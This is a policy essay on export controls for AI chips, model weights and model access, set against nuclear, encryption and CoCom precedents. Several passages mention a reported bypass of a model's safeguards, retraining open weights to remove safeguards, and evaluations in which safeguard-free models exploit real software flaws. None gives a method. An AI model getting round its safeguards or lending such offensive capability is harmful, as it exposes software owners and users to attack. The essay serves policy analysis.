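Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. To generate a token for a single user, a chip must read every weight once. The H20 can do this about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 generates text faster despite having less computing power. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the H20 is using less than 3% of its computing power. With many users, a chip can read each weight once and apply it to all their requests. If we ignore the memory that each conversation takes up, the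 H100 is faster once a chip serves more than about 44 users at once.

Computing power matters more for training than for running models because training handles large batches of data. TPP is therefore a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training but a poor one of its value for running models, including the parts of training that consist of running the model. When the US government restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the restriction also covered chips matching the H20's memory or connection speed.

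### What happened to the H20 and H200

The H20 requirement lasted only a few months before the US government let sales resume. In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which matches the H100's computing power and has faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It made chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second eligible for case-by-case review. These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000. As in 2000, officials had based the limits on products on the market. This time they restricted eligibility to chips already on sale in the United States, so a manufacturer could not design a new one to fit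 the limits. They also capped each product's shipments to China at half the number shipped to American users.

Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July the head of BIS told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

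By then Beijing was also restricting the trade. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

In November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200, in the quarter to 25 October. It said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. Washington never allowed sales of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes, and Nvidia's leading family is now Rubin, one generation later. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping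 US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Because China's import policy also held down sales, the small number of H200s delivered in 2026 is weak evidence on whether 21,000 was a sensible limit.

American policy may soon tighten again. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill. The version of the Act introduced in April would cancel existing licences for China and require officials to refuse new ones until two weeks after the government sends Congress an AI strategy.

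### Telling when a threshold is out of date

The supercomputer controls suggest checking whether a buyer can combine permitted parts to reach the forbidden performance. In 2000, buyers of supercomputers clearly could. Buyers of AI chips could to some extent while the H20 was freely exportable, since about seven H20s matched one H100 on paper, though they needed more power, space and connections.

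New products just below the threshold are another warning sign, especially if they perform the task of concern almost as well as products above it. The H20 chip, for example, ran AI models almost as well as forbidden chips. Officials can check for this by timing permitted and forbidden chips on real models instead of relying on the score used for the threshold.

A threshold can also become too strict when ordinary goods cross it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300 and came under the 2023 controls. Nvidia made a version for China that scores about 4,700. The AI OVERWATCH Act exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which spares gamers but encourages buyers to fill data centres with gaming cards.

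Officials also have to consider how much foreign supply there is, because a rival product that few customers can get does not make a threshold obsolete. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate Nvidia's H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but they also cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025.

These checks need repeating often. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, or grows about 2.6-fold in two years.

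### Fixed, indexed and quantity-based limits

A fixed limit becomes relatively stricter as chips improve. The 4,800 limit was just below the score of the best chip of 2020, but Nvidia's B300 scores about 56,000, nearly twelve times the limit. Keeping the limit fixed widens the gap between the chips a rival can buy and those American companies use. It also costs American sellers more each year and gives foreign competitors a larger market.

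Writing a fixed limit into law makes it hard to correct. In 1998 Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of munitions, and foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts. A former congressman who voted for the change, and who now opposes the chip bills, calls it a mistake in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The president regained the power to reverse it only through a law signed in January 2013. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop BIS from changing its technical limits until 24 months after the government submits the AI strategy.

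An indexed limit moves by formula. If buyers could have any chip with up to a tenth of the best chip's score, the limit would be about 5,600 today and 11,200 once the best chip's score had doubled. This suits a government that wants to keep a rival a set distance behind. It does not keep a particular capability out of reach, because the permitted chips keep improving. That would require lowering the limit, since the computing needed for a given capability has been dropping about sixfold a year. The increases of the 1990s worked like an informal index, but officials tied them to the products about to go on sale, so they did not preserve any particular lead.

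A quantity-based limit applies to the total computing power one buyer can use, so buyers can't avoid it by using a larger number of weaker chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets the limit at 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100s, 5,070 H20s or 210 B300s. Running for 100 days at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10^26 at which the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights. The limit therefore applies well before a customer can train at that scale. Enforcing it requires knowing how many chips each customer is using, including those it rents from several data centres.

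The 1990s controls are a strong argument against relying on a limit for each machine, but they don't show that chip controls must fail, because the parts of a leading AI cluster are still hard to get. BIS should use a limit on single chips to decide which sales to examine, and a limit on total computing power to decide how much any one buyer may have. Both limits should be set in regulations, and officials should review them every year and publish an account of what a buyer could do above each limit but not below it.

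## Controlling software, knowledge and access to AI models

Limits on chips work partly because someone has to make and ship each chip. Designs, programs and trained AI models are much harder to control, because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. Governments have tried keeping them secret and licensing their export. In June 2026 the United States went further and required licences for access to a running AI model.

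### Nuclear secrets and the Progressive case

American law protects nuclear weapon designs more strictly than almost any other knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to generate energy. Most government information is public unless an official classifies it, but restricted data is "born secret", even if a private citizen thinks of it without ever seeing a government document. The government can ask a court to stop someone from passing it on.

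In 1979 the government used this power against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. In March a federal judge blocked publication of his article. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

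The government's case weakened over the next six months. A researcher found mistakenly declassified reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. No appeals court decided whether the government may suppress ideas that a citizen has pieced together from public sources.

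The injunction bound one magazine but not other people who could reach the same conclusions. By going to court, the government also publicly confirmed that Morland was roughly right. Secrecy failed, but the damage was limited because a reader who wanted a bomb still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which were controlled materials.

### Why the encryption controls failed

Governments could not control encryption by restricting a scarce material. In the early 1990s the US State Department listed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting weapons. Companies could usually get permission to export mass-market products only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits.

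A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and the simplest attack is to try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes 12 seconds, trying every 56-bit key takes about nine days, and trying every 128-bit key, a length already on sale to Americans, would take about 10^20 years. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to avoid the export versions.

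Officials also had to decide when publishing something counts as exporting it. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption code, but not a disk with the same code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt PGP, an American encryption program, by scanning thousands of printed pages of its code. By then President Clinton had moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. Under the new rules, posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

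Two academics challenged these rules as censorship. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put code from his course online. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, holding that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a kind of speech. The court withdrew the ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government dropped most of the controls in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could then sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and authors could post public source code if they notified the government. That April, another appeals court agreed with Junger that the constitution protects source code.

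Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, attribute the failure of the encryption controls to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. The underlying weakness was that foreigners needed nothing from the United States to encrypt their data. The essential mathematics had been public since the 1970s, and any personal computer could run the programs. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The controls cost American companies sales but did not keep strong encryption from anyone who looked for it.

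Export controls did delay the use of strong encryption by people who relied on whatever came with their software. They also weakened security long afterwards. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

A closed AI model, whose developer keeps the weights and sells access, is easier to control than encryption was. A foreign programmer can't produce the weights just by reading a paper, because that requires training a model, which takes a great many chips. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, controlling the model becomes much more like controlling encryption.

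### The control on model weights

In January 2025 BIS tried to control model weights before they could spread. Its AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment.

BIS left open-weight models out of its controls. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. American export rules also generally exempt published software. BIS also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, since withholding them would achieve little.

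BIS never enforced the entry and formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

By then the threshold was out of date. Most of that year's Claude models fell below it, according to Kaplan's figures. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 took only about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026, which about 900 H100 chips could perform in 100 days. A threshold based on training operations measures how much computation the developer used, which is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do.

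### The order of June 2026

The first American control on AI models that a company actually had to obey concerned access, not the transfer of weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

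Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without a published rule. Commerce had used them fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model.

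Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their work lost access to them in the middle of tasks, including businesses that used them through the big cloud companies.

On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole control on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, which meant blocking more harmless requests, and had promised the government earlier access to new models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reimpose the control.

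### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Commerce gave. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used these grounds to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

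Export law applies only if something counts as an export, and a Fable 5 user receives no part of the model. The weights stay on the company's servers while the user sends text and gets text back. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might claim to control.

- **The weights.** These fit the legal definition of technology best, but a control on them would affect only employees who handle them.
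- **The outputs.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. But Commerce's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such item.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what Commerce restricted, and it has the weakest basis in earlier practice. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud was not an export.

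For users inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to citizens or permanent residents, and it requires an actual release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Querying Fable 5 reveals even less about how the model works than object code reveals about a program.

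The government can reply that BIS gave its advice before cloud software could find and exploit security flaws on request, but that is a better reason to change the law than to stretch its meaning. The House had already passed a bill in January, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later, before the case was decided.

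Unusually, Commerce also issued the June order without the interagency review that ordinary licence applications can receive. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that an is-informed letter did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans had already asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 export law sets out for emerging technologies, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the control lifted. Even a one-day review could have established that the order would cut off Americans too, because Anthropic was unable to sort its users by nationality.

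### Whether the order was justified

Officials presented the order as an emergency measure. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The order also gave the government bargaining power over AI companies, which share new models with it before release under a voluntary scheme. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS could restrict a model if they stayed out of the scheme.

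Anthropic replied that the government had overreacted. The company tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could reproduce the work that had alarmed officials. Around 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes that before restricting a closed American model, the government should show that open or foreign models don't already have the same capability.

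This is a good test, but officials should apply it to everything a model can do, not just to one demonstration. In July, British and American government evaluators compared Kimi K3, Moonshot's new open-weight model, with leading closed models whose safeguards they had switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 41 real flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, the best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

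The most capable closed models therefore had abilities worth protecting. This supports limiting who could use Mythos 5, but Anthropic was already doing that. The case for shutting off Fable 5 was much weaker, because Anthropic's tests suggest that the demonstrated work could be done without it.

Allied governments reacted badly. The European Union spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). President Macron of France welcomed the recognition that advanced models could be dangerous, but called the American response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, Newsday (2026) reported. Andrea Renda, a researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset".

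Allies have responded to similar treatment before by building their own technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear work, although British scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June order with American control of GPS, which led Europe to pay for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

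There is less evidence that the order immediately drove customers to China. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised that it had no borders. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe the release as a response to the order, but training a model takes far longer than a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing. They also report that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. That share started rising from under 2% in late 2024, long before the order.

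### How capability spreads without an export

Even a perfect ban on exporting weights would leave other routes open. One is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. In the simplest version, training minimises this quantity over all the examples:

L = −Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here q is a question, aₜ is the piece of text at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that piece, given the question and the answer so far. As L falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. The developer needs only the text that any customer receives, not the teacher's weights.

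DeepSeek demonstrated the method in January 2025 with models it was free to use. It trained a medium-sized Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, prepared largely with its own much bigger model, R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. The same Alibaba model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by having it practise on problems.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's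 terms of service restrict its use for building competing models.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers save about seven months by following American work closely. Stopping distillation alone would presumably delay them by less than that, because they also follow American work through published research.

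Nationality rules are a weak defence against distillation, because a company can use false accounts or intermediaries. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A model's developer can look for signs of this in its traffic, which customs officers do not see.

Releasing a model's weights openly spreads its capability more completely. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. The US government could forbid American companies to use Chinese open models, but this wouldn't delete the copies others already have.

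Beijing can block Chinese model weights before they are published, and in October 2026 it took a step towards doing so by proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models that meet certain thresholds. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the thresholds include 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters (weights) and a place among the world's top ten models. The ranking threshold has the advantage of adjusting automatically as models improve. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold, but the draft exempts technology that is already public.

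Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported that the Chinese government also promised automatic licences for exports involving open-source development. The controls may therefore change little at first. But according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Officials will therefore know more about what is leaving the country if they later decide to stop it.

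### Controlling a copy, a service or a person

China's draft and the American order define exports differently. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft would count installing a covered model on computers abroad as an export, but not letting foreigners use certain AI services through a website or app. China would mainly control copies of models, whereas the United States controlled a service and, through the deemed-export rule, access by particular people.

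| | Copy of the weights | Running service | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule stops | Sending the files abroad | Answering a foreign user | Sharing technology with a foreign employee or student |
| Can officials undo a mistaken release? | No | They can end access, but users keep the answers | They can end access, but people keep what they learned |
| Main way round it | Theft or publication | False accounts and rival models | Emigration and independent discovery |
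| Main cost | Fewer places where the model can run | Sudden loss for customers and allies | Loss of skilled staff |

Controls on people are likely to do the most damage to the country that imposes them. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that the June order locked out most of these laboratories' engineers. Their conclusion overstates the effect, because many foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order does not cover. But Rozenshtein observes that such a control can still exclude the researchers a company needs to fix a dangerous model.

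The nuclear and encryption cases support controlling closed weights while they are secret and dropping the controls once the weights are public. Licensing rules do little to stop theft, so governments should put more effort into helping developers protect the weights. Neither case offers a close precedent for controlling access to a model run as a service. Officials can impose or lift such controls within hours, but the controls are pointless if a rival model has the same capability. Governments should reserve them for capabilities that users can't get elsewhere, apply them to particular users where the developer can identify them, and require other departments to review each decision within a short, fixed time.

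## Getting other supplier countries to join and stay

One supplier country can undercut another's export controls, as happened recently with chipmaking tools. AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025) summarises a congressional investigation of the five largest toolmakers, which sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024. As Washington tightened the rules for the three American companies among them, the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron sold substantially more to Chinese firms subject to American restrictions. Tokyo Electron is the clearer example of undercutting, because it competes directly with American makers of etching and deposition tools. No American company makes lithography machines like ASML's, so some of ASML's extra sales probably came from Chinese customers stocking up before further controls.

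Every supplier country has an incentive to keep selling while the others stop, because its companies pick up the orders the others give up and it still gets most of the added security. The more the others comply, the more it can earn by not complying.

Four things have helped governments resist the temptation to sell. A shared threat makes controls seem worth the lost sales. Security guarantees give allies something to lose if they defy their protector. Access to civil technology rewards countries for joining, and pressure, such as the threat of losing a large market, discourages them from staying out.

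### The nuclear bargain and the suppliers' group

The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied heavily on offering access to civil technology. States that renounced the bomb and accepted inspections gained a recognised right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of shared technology. The states that already had the bomb promised not to pass it on and to negotiate towards disarmament, though with no deadline. Article III also bound suppliers, allowing members to export nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under inspection.

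France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and several countries with weapons programmes refused to sign. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion, which did not violate the treaty because India had never joined. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

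India's 1974 nuclear test alarmed the supplier countries, which were still competing for customers. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with reactors, and France was arranging to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for such sales, and this became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it could take part because the group was separate from the treaty. American pressure helped to stop the Korean and Pakistani sales, although the Brazilian deal went ahead.

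In 1975 the CIA listed ten more countries that might build a bomb, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to do so. Carl Robichaud, writing in *Asterisk*, attributes this to supplier controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and security guarantees, which Washington renewed for allies that gave up nuclear ambitions. He thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more. His account makes it hard to tell how much the Nuclear Suppliers Group achieved alone, but the group did show that rivals could cooperate on supply, because Moscow and Washington both feared a world with more nuclear states.

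In 2008, at the request of the United States, the group weakened its own rule by exempting India from the requirement that a buyer accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities. China had joined the group in 2004 but kept selling reactors to Pakistan, which did not meet that requirement either.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated the embargo on the Soviet bloc, depended more on fear of a common enemy. It began work in Paris around the start of 1950, without a treaty and largely in secret. By 1989 its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods.

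Decisions had to be unanimous. A member that wanted to sell a controlled item to the Soviet bloc for civil use asked the committee for an exception, which any other member could block. For less sensitive goods, governments could approve the sale themselves and tell the others. The United States was usually the strictest member, but in the late 1970s it filed more than half of the requests for exceptions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it stopped requesting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union and asked its allies to do the same.

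A 1951 US law threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents almost always excused such sales, because cutting off an ally's aid would have weakened the alliance. Any CoCom member could veto an exception for another member, but the veto could not make a government enforce a rule it no longer accepted. In 1957 Britain abandoned CoCom's tougher embargo on China and applied the rules for trade with the Soviet bloc instead, and most other members followed.

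American pressure failed more openly in 1982. The Reagan administration barred European subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. Allied governments told those companies to honour their contracts, and the administration lifted the ban within five months.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules began at about the same time. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard four very large nine-axis milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. Both companies told their governments that they were exporting simpler equipment.

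More accurately shaped propellers make less noise, so American officials said the machines would make Soviet submarines harder to detect. The submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived, so it is uncertain how much the machines contributed.

In December 1985 a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom's chairman. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The case became public only in 1987, after the United States had pressed both governments to investigate.

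Several members of Congress responded by smashing a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The chairman and president of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned, although the parent company denied knowing of the sale. Two Toshiba Machine executives received suspended prison sentences. A 1988 law closed the American market to Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred both parent companies from most American government contracts. Japan lengthened the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff, and Norway also tightened its controls. Norwegian police found that companies in several other CoCom countries had also sold advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union.

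American pressure succeeded in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case because the companies had broken rules that Japan and Norway themselves accepted. It failed over the pipeline, where the United States was trying to impose a rule that its allies had rejected.

### The looser Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Western governments wanted Russia to help keep weapons from other countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement started in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Unlike CoCom members, they cannot veto one another's sales. They tell one another about some of the sales they refuse, but another member may then make the sale. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, promise to consult before selling something that another member has refused to sell.

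Changing Wassenaar's common list still requires consensus, which has been much harder to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States and several allies therefore began introducing matching national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology without waiting for the group. China, the main target of the AI chip controls, has never been a member of Wassenaar.

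### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines

The Wassenaar Arrangement did not help keep advanced lithography machines from China. During Trump's first term, ASML was about to ship one of its extreme-ultraviolet machines to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials shared an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export licence lapse.

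The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022 before reaching agreement with its allies, who then aligned their controls with it step by step. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its controls in July 2023. That September, the Dutch began requiring licences for ASML's most advanced deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, a technology one generation older than extreme ultraviolet. The United States then claimed authority over two less advanced ASML models, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing them under its own rules.

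A large gap remains in servicing, which these machines depend on. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still are.

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would give allies a fixed period to match US controls on equipment and servicing, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The House version allows 240 days, while the Senate's allows 150, with a possible extension of up to 90. At the start of December, Congress was deciding whether to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

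The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill, and the EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* reported. This dispute reflects a wider disagreement about threats, whereas CoCom's members agreed on the enemy. The Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that Washington's friendliness towards Moscow has made Europeans suspicious.

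The MATCH Act resembles the pipeline ban more than the Toshiba case, because it would enforce limits that the Netherlands has not accepted. The bill's supporters can point out that the Dutch have given way before and that ASML depends on American components, which may be enough to secure formal compliance.

### Ranking friends in tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to determine where in the world advanced chips could go. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers.

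- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany, had nearly free access.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, along with Macau, remained largely cut off.
- All other countries could buy small quantities freely and larger ones up to a national limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, which is about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centre operators that met American security requirements could get more.

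The tiers divided the European Union, with ten member states in the top tier and 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one, although the EU is a single market and most of those 17 belong to NATO. The European Commission objected that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Israel, India and Singapore were also in the middle tier. Middle-tier countries had to accept American conditions on chips they could previously buy, and had no say in the ranking.

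The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, partly because it had offended countries in its second tier. No one ever had to comply, so there is no evidence on whether the limits would have reduced smuggling or pushed buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

### Pax Silica and the five countries

The administration's own coalition, Pax Silica, began in December 2025. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, its founder, the State Department official Jacob Helberg, described it as a response to rivals who use supply chains for coercion. Members work together on minerals, chips, energy and data centres. Bean, who supports the group, writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by mid-2026, but notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused.

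On 15 November 2026 ten members, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore, signed a further declaration. It describes the protection of sensitive technologies as "a shared endeavor" and sets up working groups, but doesn't require anyone to refuse a sale (text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan, which are essential to making advanced chips, did not sign.

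The day after Singapore endorsed a shared effort, the Commerce Department announced unilateral controls that covered it. Advanced chips would need a licence to enter Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers would divert them to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

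Concern about Singapore was reasonable. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue by place of sale, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore offered to help American officials carry out checks but repeated that it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Malaysia told its data centre operators to comply.

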